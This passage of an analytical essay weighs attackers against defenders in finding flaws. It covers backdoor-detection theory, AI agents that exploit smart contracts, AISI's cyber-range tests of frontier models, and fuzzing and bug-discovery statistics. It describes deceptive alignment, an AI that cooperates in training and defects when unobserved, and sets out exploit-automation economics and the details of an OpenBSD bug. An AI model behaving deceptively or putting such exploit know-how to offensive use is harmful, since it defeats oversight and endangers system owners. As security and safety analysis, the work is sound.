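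The sample can't be too large. With ε at 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 inputs would have a 63 per cent chance of including an altered one. The defender therefore uses samples of about 1/(5ε), here 2,000, each with at most a one in five chance of including an altered input. With d = 20, a rule learned from a clean sample of this size is wrong at most about 1 per cent of the time. Because some samples will be contaminated, the defender repeats the procedure with fresh ones and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function. About 1,400 repetitions bring the risk from contamination below 0.1 per cent. Most of the defender's remaining 3 per cent chance of losing comes from inputs that the learned rules themselves tend to get wrong.

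Christiano and colleagues conclude that, without limits on computing, defence is "exactly as hard as learning", meaning that the VC dimension determines the difficulty of both. The attacker's task is easier because the attacker is given the trigger and only has to find a function that fits it.

### Defence without learning

The prediction method behind the general theorem takes exponential time, but for many classes the defender can replace it with an efficient (polynomial-time) learner. The voting procedure is then efficient too, and it works whenever ε is small enough compared with the input length and the failure rate the defender can tolerate. Efficiently learnable classes can therefore also be defended efficiently.

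The converse is false, at least if programs can use a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues proved this with a class of 2^n random functions. No efficient learner can predict their outputs, because each output is effectively an independent coin toss. But any two of the functions differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and a defender who accepts everything wins. They also show that the defender can win when the attacker can always plant a backdoor, by allowing each function to have one special-cased input with its own output. The special case is visible in the function's description, so the defender only has to check whether the input matches it.

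These classes are artificial. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar example exists without the random oracle, assuming one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. They leave open whether there is a natural class that people can defend efficiently but can't learn efficiently.

Decision trees are a more natural example of a case where defence takes less computation than learning. A decision tree tests one switch at a time, branching left or right after each test, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. Someone who knows the tree can defend it by running it once on the suspicious input and counting how many different switches it tests. If it tests too many, the defender rejects the input.

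To see why, suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and all switch settings are equally likely. A leaf that the tree reaches after testing k different switches receives a fraction 2^-k of all settings, so a leaf at least 17 tests deep receives fewer than 1 in 100,000. The defender rejects any setting that takes 17 tests or more. Since there are at most 1,000 such leaves, this wrongly rejects ordinary settings at most 1 per cent of the time.

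The clean and backdoored trees disagree on the trigger, so they also disagree on every setting that reaches the same two leaves. If these leaves are a and b tests deep, at least a fraction 2^-(a+b) of all settings reach both. With ε below 1 in 10 billion, a + b must be at least 34. The trigger is random, so it almost always reaches a leaf of the clean tree that is at most 16 tests deep. Its leaf in the backdoored tree must then be at least 18 tests deep, and the defender rejects the trigger. This defence needs no samples and takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas any learner needs many examples. Its proof depends on uniformly random inputs.

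Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it uses the way a function computes its answers and not only the answers, and this defence qualifies. Extending the idea to logical formulas looks harder. A defender might look for parts of a formula that receive unusual inputs when the trigger arrives, but an attacker can rewrite the formula so that every part receives only common inputs. The defender may be able to expose the trigger by rewriting the formula again. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant flaws in general programs that no efficient inspector can detect, even given the whole program and the triggering input.

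### Flaws that nobody planted

Most software flaws are accidents, and nobody starts out knowing how to trigger them. The auditor and the attacker must therefore do the same search, as with the toy lock when its programmer has forgotten about the test routine.

A problem closely related to Learning With Errors shows that a search need not be any easier when nobody planted the answer. In the *Small Integer Solution* problem, someone receives a list of random rows of numbers and looks for a combination with small coefficients that adds up to zero. With rows of four numbers modulo 17, any 17 rows have such a combination, even if nobody planted one. The 17 rows have 131,072 subsets but only 83,521 possible totals, so two subsets must have the same total, and subtracting one from the other gives zero.

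The MIT lecture notes place Learning With Errors in a "planted world", where a solution exists because someone put it there, and Small Integer Solution in a "total world", where a solution always exists. They report no difference so far in how hard the two problems are for algorithms, but the two differ in what cryptographers can build from them. Small Integer Solution gives one-way functions, while public-key encryption requires Learning With Errors because someone must hold the answer.

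But not every planted flaw gives the attacker a cryptographic advantage. In poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor by slipping examples into a model's training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers separately whether a defender can get examples of the trigger and whether reconstructing the trigger from them is harder than installing it was. The part of the model that recognises the trigger has to fit inside the model, so a defender who knows the model's design can search among recognisers of the same type and size. With enough labelled examples, this is an ordinary learning problem. For one family of triggers, labels from an existing method were enough to reconstruct triggers of up to moderate complexity, though more complex ones took more samples.

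The examples can still be hard to get, because having the model's weights does not provide them and the attacker can make the trigger rare or disguise it. In practice, defenders get them by trying to break the model or by investigating incidents. The attacker's advantage may therefore last only until the defender has seen enough attacks.

Christiano and colleagues were concerned about *deceptive alignment*, a third kind of flaw, which arises during training without anyone intending it. An AI system with this flaw would learn to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop cooperating when those signs are absent. In their game, f would be the cooperative system, f* the deceptive one, and x* an input, rare in training, on which f* stops cooperating.

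They point out that the comparison fails at the rule that makes their game winnable. The trigger in the game is chosen at random, but a deceptive system's trigger need not be. It would depend on the training data and the design of the model. The voting defence is also less convincing here, because it trains new models to check the old one, and a similar training process produced the problem. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the model that infers whether it is in training. The defender would also have a complete record of how the system was made, including its training data, which the defender in the game lacks. That record might be enough to identify the trigger even if the finished model is too complicated to interpret.

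## Who profits when both sides have the same scanner at the same price?

When a flaw is an accident, the auditor and the attacker face the same search and may even run the same tool. Whether either of them searches depends on what a find is worth to them. Smart contracts are a good place to study this because they hold money. They are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and carry out trades, loans and transfers without human involvement. Owners usually publish the source code, and anyone can copy the blockchain to their own machine and test attacks there. Xiao, Killian and colleagues give the example of Balancer, a trading application. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error in it to withdraw over $120 million of other users' money.

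### A scanner that tests its own finds

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes a scanner called A1, which gives a language model tools to read a contract and run attacks on a copy of the blockchain. An attack counts only if the attacker ends with more money than they started with, so every find comes with a working exploit. The model gets five attempts and sees what went wrong after each.

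One contract let anyone become its owner. A1 first tried to get permission to create new tokens, but the attempt failed. On its second attempt, it took ownership and created tokens, but there was no market to sell them in. On its third, it redeemed the tokens with the project itself and gained $3,885.

Gervais and Zhou tested six models, twice each, on 36 contracts that real attackers had already exploited:

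| Model | Runs that produced an exploit | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 54.2% | $3.59 |
| o3 | 43.1% | $0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | $0.56 |
| Qwen3 | 18.1% | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7% | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | $0.03 |

At least one run succeeded on 26 of the 36 contracts. The paper reports an 88.5 per cent success rate for o3-pro, but that figure excludes the ten contracts that no model solved. O3-pro solved 23 of all 36 contracts in two runs, or 64 per cent.

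### A tenfold gap in break-even values

Gervais and Zhou then asked what happens when everyone has such a scanner. In their model, an attacker and a defender each pay c = $3 to scan a contract, and each has an even chance of reaching a flaw first. A share ρ of contracts have a flaw, and exploiting it yields V. The attacker keeps all of V. The defender is an outsider who reports the flaw and collects a bounty, a fraction b of V. The expected profits per scan are

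attacker: ρV/2 − c

bounty hunter: ρbV/2 − c.

Setting each expected profit to zero gives the *break-even value*, the exploit value at which scanning pays for itself. It is 2c/ρ for the attacker and 2c/(bρ) for the bounty hunter. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw and the bounty is 10 per cent, the attacker breaks even at $6,000 and the bounty hunter at $60,000. For an exploit worth $20,000, the attacker expects to gain $7 per scan and the bounty hunter to lose $2.

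When an exploit is worth more than $60,000, both sides make money, but the attacker can expand much faster. Finding one flaw takes 1,000 scans on average, which cost $3,000. A $100,000 exploit pays for 33,000 more scans, whereas the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that attackers may come to dominate unless bounties approach the full value of the exploit or defenders' costs fall by a factor of ten.

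### What the owner stands to lose

Gervais and Zhou's model leaves out the contract's owner, but the owner's profit follows from their assumptions. Suppose attackers will exploit any flaw the owner doesn't find first, and the owner would bear the whole loss. An owner who scans the live contract and wins half the races avoids an average loss of ρV/2, so the expected gain is ρV/2 − c, the same as the attacker's. An owner who scans *before* release doesn't have to race anyone, so the expected gain is ρV − c.

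| Who scans | Value of a find | Chance of being first | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | V | 1/2 | $6,000 |
| Bounty hunter | V/10 | 1/2 | $60,000 |
| Owner, after release | V | 1/2 | $6,000 |
| Owner, before release | V | 1 | $3,000 |

Everyone in the table pays the same for the search, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from the size of the bounty. In a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Zhou similarly advises project teams to run tools like A1 themselves, because the teams have as much at stake as the attacker, while rewards for outsiders are often capped.

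How much this helps depends on who would bear the loss. The money in a contract often belongs to its users, and an owner who would bear only a tenth of the loss has as little incentive to scan a live contract as the bounty hunter does.

The dollar figures are rough because the model assumes that a scan never misses a flaw and costs slightly less than o3-pro's average. With the measured success rate of 54.2 per cent and cost of $3.59, the attacker's break-even value rises to between about $9,000 and $13,000, depending on how often the two sides miss the same flaws. The bounty hunter's break-even value is still ten times higher, and the owner's before release is about $6,600. A cheaper AI model would lower all three values. In A1's results, o3 succeeded about four-fifths as often as o3-pro at a tenth of the price.

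### A scan of 2,849 live contracts

The share of flawed contracts, ρ, is hard to learn from a test set in which every contract has a flaw. Xiao and colleagues came closer to measuring it by scanning contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025 and kept the 2,849 that were for actively traded tokens, had published source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading. They ran the scans on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so no real money was at risk.

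GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. In one contract, a function meant only to calculate a user's reward also credited the user with extra tokens every time it ran. In the other, anyone could claim certain trading fees if the creator of a token hadn't named a recipient. The GPT-5 scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $109 per exploit.

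Two flaws in 2,849 contracts is a rate of 0.07 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent in Gervais and Zhou's example. The profit depends on having no competition. If a rival had been first half the time, the expected income would have been $1,847, about half the cost of the scan. Even without rivals, a bounty hunter earning 10 per cent would have received $369 and lost about $3,100 after paying for the scan. With only two finds, the estimates are very uncertain. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 400 to one in 12,000, so for an unopposed scan to break even, each flaw would have to be worth between about $500 and $14,000.

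Xiao and colleagues report that the tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70 per cent over four generations of Claude models, so the same computing budget bought 3.4 times as many exploits. If both sides' scanning costs fell that much, the attacker's break-even value would drop from $6,000 to about $1,800 and the bounty hunter's from $60,000 to about $18,000. The bounty hunter's break-even value would still be ten times the attacker's, but attackers could profitably scan many smaller contracts.

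Models have also become better at exploiting flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, tested Claude Mythos Preview on 12 contracts whose exploits became public after 1 January 2026. It had eight tries at each contract and exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulation. A scanner this good would rarely miss a flaw, which would bring the real figures closer to the model's. The test doesn't measure the cost of searching thousands of contracts, most of them sound.

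### Who gets there first?

Two equal rivals who start together each have an even chance of winning, but there could be many more than two. If k equally capable parties scan the same contract, each expects to earn 1/k of the prize. At ρ = 0.1 per cent, an exploit worth $100,000 is worth an average of $100 per scan before it is divided, so 33 attackers can scan at $3 each before the average profit disappears. A bounty hunter who joined them would expect to earn about 30 cents from a $3 scan, and an owner scanning the live contract would have about a 3 per cent chance of being first. An owner who scans before release still breaks even when the exploit is worth $3,000, however many attackers are waiting.

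The larger prize may also lead attackers to search harder. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models each searcher's chance of being first as depending on their effort relative to everyone else's. In its main example, 10 attackers compete with about 26 expert researchers for a prize roughly three times as large as the researchers' reward. The figures imply that the attackers reach about 58 per cent of severe bugs first, so each attacker is more than three times as likely to win as each researcher. These numbers are illustrative and were not estimated from data. In the model, raising the bounty makes researchers win more often and attackers less often.

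A head start matters too. For 19 of the past thefts, Gervais and Zhou worked out how long the flaw had been open before the attack. They then estimated how often A1 would have produced an exploit before the attacker struck, if its analysis had started late. For o3-pro:

| Delay before A1 starts | Chance of finding an exploit in time |
|---|---|
| none | 46.5% |
| 1 hour | 45.3% |
| 6 hours | 38.1% |
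| 1 day | 27.0% |
| 7 days | 21.0% |

(The paper's abstract reports a much steeper fall, from 86–89 per cent to 6–21 per cent, but the first range covers only whether a run finishes in time, while the second also counts whether it succeeds.)

These estimates assume that only defenders have A1. An average o3-pro run took 34 minutes, so an attacker who scanned every contract as soon as it was released could often finish before a defender who started an hour later had begun. Only the contract's owner can be sure of starting before the attacker.

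### The cost of false alarms

Scanning costs more than the model's $3 if someone has to check the results. A1 largely avoids that extra cost by running each attack, and the owner can use the same test as the attacker. But only attacks that make money pass the test. An owner also needs to know about flaws that would let someone freeze the contract's funds without taking them, and A1 would discard those.

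Ordinary software often has no such automatic test, and a defect can be easy to suspect but hard to confirm. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) therefore counts validation as part of the cost of producing a finding. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other firms, received 76 per cent more reports in a year and confirmed about a quarter of the findings as exploitable. At the software company Elastic, a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, according to the company's *Agents vs. agents*. If only a quarter of reports were confirmed, as at HackerOne, that would be two to four hours for each real flaw. Elastic now has an AI system do the first assessment for about $2 per report. The system's assessment matches the human decision 85 per cent of the time, and a person still makes the final decision.

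Even rare false alarms can cancel the owner's advantage. Suppose one scan in 20 raises a false alarm that costs $100 in engineer time to dismiss. That adds $5 to the average cost of a scan, and the owner's break-even value before release rises from $3,000 to $8,000. An attacker who can discard failed attacks automatically still breaks even at $6,000.

False alarms also make bounties harder to run. Oyama and colleagues note that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Other programmes now demand a working demonstration, a deposit or a record of valid reports. These rules burden researchers but not attackers, who never submit anything. In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9 and raise the attackers' share of first finds from about 58 to 81 per cent. The software's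 owner still benefits if handling reports is expensive enough, but owners with more to lose from an attack need a larger saving. The model probably understates the benefit of the rules because it doesn't include the worthless reports they are meant to deter.

### Contracts without an active owner

Some contracts have nobody to run the scan or pay a bounty. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that nobody can alter a smart contract's code after deployment, and that owners may be anonymous and offer no way to report a flaw. With no bounty (b = 0), a bounty hunter loses money on every scan, however much the contract holds.

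Xiao and colleagues found flaws in two contracts. The developers of the first didn't reply, but an anonymous volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second. Four days after their AI agent found that flaw, an attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

Attackers seem to be paying more attention to old contracts. The security firm CertiK counted 73 exploits of contracts at least a year old in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025, according to figures LCX republished. An auditor at another firm told DL News that attackers were trying identical exploits on many contracts at once, which suggests automation. Truebit lost about $26 million through an older contract in January 2026, according to The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026). Nobody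 has confirmed that the thief used AI, and CertiK's investigator says such use is hard to prove.

Owners of new contracts can try to make the attacker's search harder than their own. Huang and colleagues split a contract across several blockchain addresses, keeping the source code public but giving only the project's chosen auditors a map of how the parts connect. In tests on 387 flawed contracts, AI agents identified the flaw in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 23.5 per cent without the split. If successful exploits fell in proportion, the attacker's break-even value would rise about 3.6 times, while the chosen auditors' costs would hardly change. Independent bounty hunters don't get the map either, so their break-even value would rise as much as the attacker's. Abandoned contracts can't be protected this way because they have no owner to redeploy them.

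## Does the side with more computing power win?

In the smart-contract model, both sides pay the same few dollars for each scan, but one side may be able to afford far more scans. In April 2026, there was a dispute about how much that matters. The evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes several models' attacks on The Last Ones, a simulated company network.

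Taking over this network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Performance kept improving as the token budget increased, up to the 100 million limit.

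### Security as proof of work

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig concluded that the owner of a system must use more tokens to look for exploits than attackers will. The title refers to cryptocurrencies in which computers compete to find a number that passes an arbitrary test. Nobody knows a shortcut, so whoever makes the most guesses wins most often. Breunig thinks that searching for exploits now works the same way. Cheaper computing wouldn't help the owner, because attackers will spend up to the market value of an exploit. If the price of a token halves, attackers can buy twice as many, and the owner has to do the same.

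Breunig expects programmers who work with AI agents to add a third stage, "hardening", after writing and reviewing code. Agents would then look for exploits until the money ran out. The argument also favours widely used open-source libraries over private replacements written by AI, because all of a library's users can share the cost of securing it, as Willison (2026) points out in a post also called *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. If 1,000 companies each spent $1,000 on scanning the same library, each would benefit from a $1 million search. But Breunig concedes that a popular library is also a more valuable target, so attackers would spend more on it too.

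### What repeated runs buy

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, p was about 0.3. At that rate, three runs would produce at least one success 66 per cent of the time, and nine runs 96 per cent of the time. One success takes 1/p runs on average, or 3.3 here. Breunig puts the cost of a run at $12,500, which gives about $42,000 per success. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of p. It could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, which would put the cost per success between $19,000 and $187,000.

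The price of a run is even less certain. Breunig's figure is $125 per million tokens. But in July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, or 85 cents per million. Mythos Preview may well have cost more per token than Opus, but probably not 150 times more. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) used the same test results to estimate a cost of $2,900 to $3,500 per success. It argued that a human expert would be cheaper, at $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours' work. If the work took 20 hours, as AISI estimates, the expert would cost about as much as the model.

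Breunig's comparison between the two sides doesn't depend on the price, as long as both pay the same. But the price does set the attacker's break-even value, which would be about $42,000 on Breunig's figure and about $3,000 on Bowley's.

### Flaws that more runs don't find

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, replied on his blog, antirez, that proof of work is the wrong comparison. In a cryptocurrency, enough guesses are certain to produce a number that passes the test. But repeated runs of a language model on the same code eventually cover every line of reasoning the model is likely to follow, after which further runs only repeat them and the limit is the model's ability.

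His example is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw is in the code that handles SACK messages, which tell a sender which pieces of data have arrived. To find the exploit, a searcher has to combine three facts. The code doesn't properly check where a reported range of data starts. A number in the calculation can overflow, wrapping around when it passes the largest value the computer can store. Together, these two problems can send the program into a branch it should never reach, where it tries to use a record that doesn't exist. The missing check looks harmless on its own, because another check requires the start of the range to come before its end.

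In his trials, antirez found that weak models sometimes reported the missing check or the overflow, because both resemble common bugs, but didn't work out how the two combine. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false guesses but still missed the real problem. He didn't say how many runs he did, so we can't tell from the trials how small p was.

If p is 0, the formula gives a success rate of 0 for any number of runs. Because language models choose their words partly at random, p may be tiny rather than 0, but this makes little difference in practice. If p is one in a billion and a run costs $1, a success costs $1 billion on average.

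The auditor's harder problem is telling a p of zero from a moderately small one. Ten failed runs in a row only put an upper limit on p of 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the auditor doesn't know whether to buy more runs or wait for a better model.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an auditor's model has a 30 per cent chance per run of finding each of six of them and no chance of finding the other four. Ten runs will find 5.8 flaws on average. A hundred runs will almost certainly find all six, and a million runs will find no more. Once the auditor has repaired those six, every further run finds nothing, just as it would if the program had no flaws. An attacker with the same model will also find nothing, but an attacker with a better one may find the remaining four.

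### Each new flaw costs more than the last

Many flaws turn up only rarely, falling between those that turn up every few runs and those that never do. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much computing it takes to find these rare flaws. Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total.

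The researchers divided the recorded times by the number of machines rather than running thousands of machines, so a crash after 512 minutes on one machine counted as a crash after one minute on 512 machines. This assumes the machines share their progress instantly, so in practice the same speedup would take more machines.

Adding machines made finding the same flaws much faster. On a set of 25 programs with one known flaw each, 512 machines could find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding more flaws in the same time multiplied the number of machines needed with each additional flaw. If each new flaw doubles that number, ten more flaws take 1,024 times as many machines, and twenty more take about a million times as many.

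Böhme and Falk explain this by adding up the repeated-run formula over all the flaws. If a random input triggers flaw i with probability p_i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

Suppose one input in a thousand triggers the first flaw, one in ten thousand the second and one in a hundred thousand the third. Each flaw then takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before. The fuzzer didn't find two of the known flaws in any of 20 six-hour runs, so we can't tell from the data whether they were very rare or impossible for it to trigger.

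The same sum tells us what the defender leaves for the attacker. Suppose the defender tries D random inputs and repairs every flaw they reveal, and the attacker then tries A inputs with the same fuzzer. The attacker is in effect continuing the defender's search, so the expected number of flaws the attacker finds is

S(D + A) − S(D).

If every doubling of the inputs reveals one more flaw, this equals log₂(1 + A/D):

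| Attacker's budget compared with the defender's | Flaws the attacker can expect to find |
|---|---|
| one hundredth | 0.014 |
| one tenth | 0.14 |
| equal | 1 |
| ten times | 3.5 |
| a hundred times | 6.7 |

So when both sides have the same tool, Breunig is right that the ratio of their budgets matters. But nothing special happens at the point where the defender starts to outspend the attacker. A defender who spends exactly as much still leaves the attacker one flaw on average, and one flaw may be all the attacker needs. Getting that number down to 0.14 takes ten times the attacker's budget. (The calculation assumes that repairs don't introduce new flaws. If the program starts to run out of flaws, the defender does better than this.)

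Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding new flaws with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and repairs five critical ones. An attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most about five more in a month. For an attacker with 5 million machines, Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding any at 15 per cent or less. That seems too low, since the calculation above allows for 1.2 flaws on average.

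Their results hold for a fixed fuzzer. A better tool can raise p for flaws that were previously out of reach, and AISI's later tests give some idea of how much that can matter.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. By the repeated-run formula, one run at 60 per cent gives the same chance of at least one success as about 2.6 runs at 30 per cent. The newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version had never solved this range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

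An attack with many steps magnifies small differences in ability. If a model had the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, it would need a 96.3 per cent chance per step to finish 30 per cent of its runs, and 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. This is a rough picture, since some steps are much harder than others, and a single step that the model can't pass would stop every run. AISI also found that recent models gained the most from larger token budgets. Spending therefore still matters as models improve, and an extra dollar may even buy more.

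In July, AISI tested two cheaper models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2, at about $46 a run, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 a run but didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skills or couldn't sustain a long plan. But on shorter tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

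AISI then built a much harder range, called Zero Energy. The Last Ones contained weaknesses that its designers had put there for models to find, while Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first results, from three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI spent five months on the range with help from a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The costs and times also come from that article:

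| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Eight months earlier, taking over the weaker network cost about 17 times as much, even on Bowley's lower estimate. With twelve successes in twelve runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate, p, is at least 78 per cent.

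GPT-5.6 Sol's failure supports Sanfilippo's view, because the model was not weak. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly completed The Last Ones. More runs might eventually have produced a success on Zero Energy, but the newer models succeeded without them. Both Astra models always succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 40 per cent as much as the other.

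"Hardened" can mean different things, though. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found in September that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones.

### An attack is not an audit

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what members of the public could do with them. In Zero Energy, no defenders responded to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. In The Last Ones, too, the models started inside the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for them.

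Alarms can stop an attacker from simply buying more runs. Suppose each run has a 30 per cent chance of success, and each failed run has a 50 per cent chance of locking the attacker out permanently. The attacker then gets in only 46 per cent of the time, however large the budget. The owner, by contrast, can rehearse the attack on a copy of the network as often as the budget allows. The owner loses this advantage with software that anyone can download, because the attacker can also practise on a private copy.

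The ranges also measure only the attacker's task. A run succeeds when the model finds a single route to a full takeover. The scores don't measure whether a model can list the other routes, repair the network or certify that no route remains. An owner could use a $168 run to find one route, close it and run the model again, but AISI's results don't show how many rounds it would take to close every route.

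### More runs or a better model?

If each run costs c dollars and finds a given flaw with probability p, finding the flaw costs c/p dollars on average. Suppose a run costs $1.19 with a cheap model and $168 with a better model that always finds the flaw. The cheap model then costs less on average if it finds the flaw more often than once in 141 runs.

The side with more computing power will often win when the flaw is of a common kind, as with the shorter tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved. Both sides can afford the tool needed to find these flaws, so the outcome depends on how much each is willing to spend. For a flaw like the one in OpenBSD, a weaker model may succeed far less than once in 141 runs, or never, and extra spending on that model is wasted.

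Recent repairs suggest that earlier searches missed many flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in one month. British officials attribute the surge partly to AI. The counts don't separate the effect of better models from that of more searching. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

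A side with a better model may not keep that advantage for long. AISI estimated in July that the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months on its tests. So an owner who gets early access to a strong model has a few months to run it and repair what it finds before attackers can download something similar.

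## How many of the attacker's flaws does the defender find first?

Early access to a strong model helps an owner only if it reveals flaws that attackers would have found later. In a large program, the two sides may find different flaws. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, quantified this problem in 2001.

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson supposes that a product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. The attacker works alone and does 1,000 hours of testing a year. The defender is an army security officer who can do 10 million hours a year with the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments.

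With a million bugs to find, testing turns up about one every 1,000 hours. In a year, the attacker therefore finds about one bug, and the defender, with 10 million hours of testing, finds about 10,000. But the defender has only a 1 per cent chance of having found any particular bug, including the attacker's, because each bug takes an average of a billion hours to find. (Anderson gives figures of 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which would require 100 million hours of testing. The lower figures follow from his example's inputs and strengthen his point.) After ten years, the attacker has found about ten bugs, and the defender's chance of having found any particular bug is still below 10 per cent.

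In the earlier calculation based on Böhme and Falk's fuzzing results, an attacker with a hundredth of the defender's budget could expect to find only 0.014 flaws. Anderson's attacker has a ten-thousandth of the defender's budget and can still expect to find 0.99. The results differ because the fuzzing calculation had a few common flaws and many rare ones, so the defender was likely to find the same common ones as the attacker, whereas Anderson's bugs are all equally rare. To halve the attacker's expected finds, the defender would need 693 million hours of testing, against the attacker's 1,000.

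Anderson considered some ways out of this "statistical trap". If only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs 100 helpers to find one in a year, but the defender still has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the same one. A repair that removes many bugs at once helps more, as when a new compiler stops a whole class of memory errors. The owner could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search thoroughly, though Anderson expected commercial pressure to prevent that.

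### When better access helps both sides equally

Better tools may not solve the defender's problem, because attackers often get them too. Publishing source code, for example, makes bugs easier for everyone to find. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson proved that under standard assumptions the benefits to attackers and defenders cancel out.

Testing removes the easiest bugs first, so in the model Anderson uses, after t hours of testing and repair, the remaining bugs turn up at a rate of about K/t per hour, where K depends on the code's initial quality. Suppose hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Then t hours of testing achieve as much as t/λ hours with the source would have, so someone who had the source could find the remaining bugs at a rate of λK/t. An attacker without it finds them λ times more slowly, at K/t again.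 If K is 1 and the owner has tested for 10,000 hours, the attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug, whether the source is open or closed.

Under the same law, an attacker who searches for A hours after the defender has searched for D hours can expect to find K · ln(1 + A/D) flaws. For K = 1.44, this is the log₂(1 + A/D) of the fuzzing calculation. The two sides can therefore still differ in success, depending on their budgets and the quality of the code, because the theorem removes only the effect of openness.

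The proof assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that testers find them at random and that the owner fixes each one immediately. Anderson lists many ways in which real systems differ. Most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had a patch, and IBM at one time typically fixed a mainframe bug only when customers reported it for the eighth time. Bugs also occur in related groups. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs attracted little outside attention for about 20 years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed.

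Testers don't search at random. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, then show several bugs as soon as a second person tries it. A defender may therefore gain little from extra hours spent on the same kind of test. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010) model the search as a race between several parties, some of whom want to repair errors and some to exploit them.

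### The same budgets with different overlaps

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender searches first, repairing everything it finds. If p is the attacker's chance of finding a particular flaw and d is the defender's, the attacker can expect to find

Σ p(1 − d)

flaws, adding up over all 100. The *overlap* is the share of the attacker's potential finds that the defender has already removed, Σ pd / Σ p.

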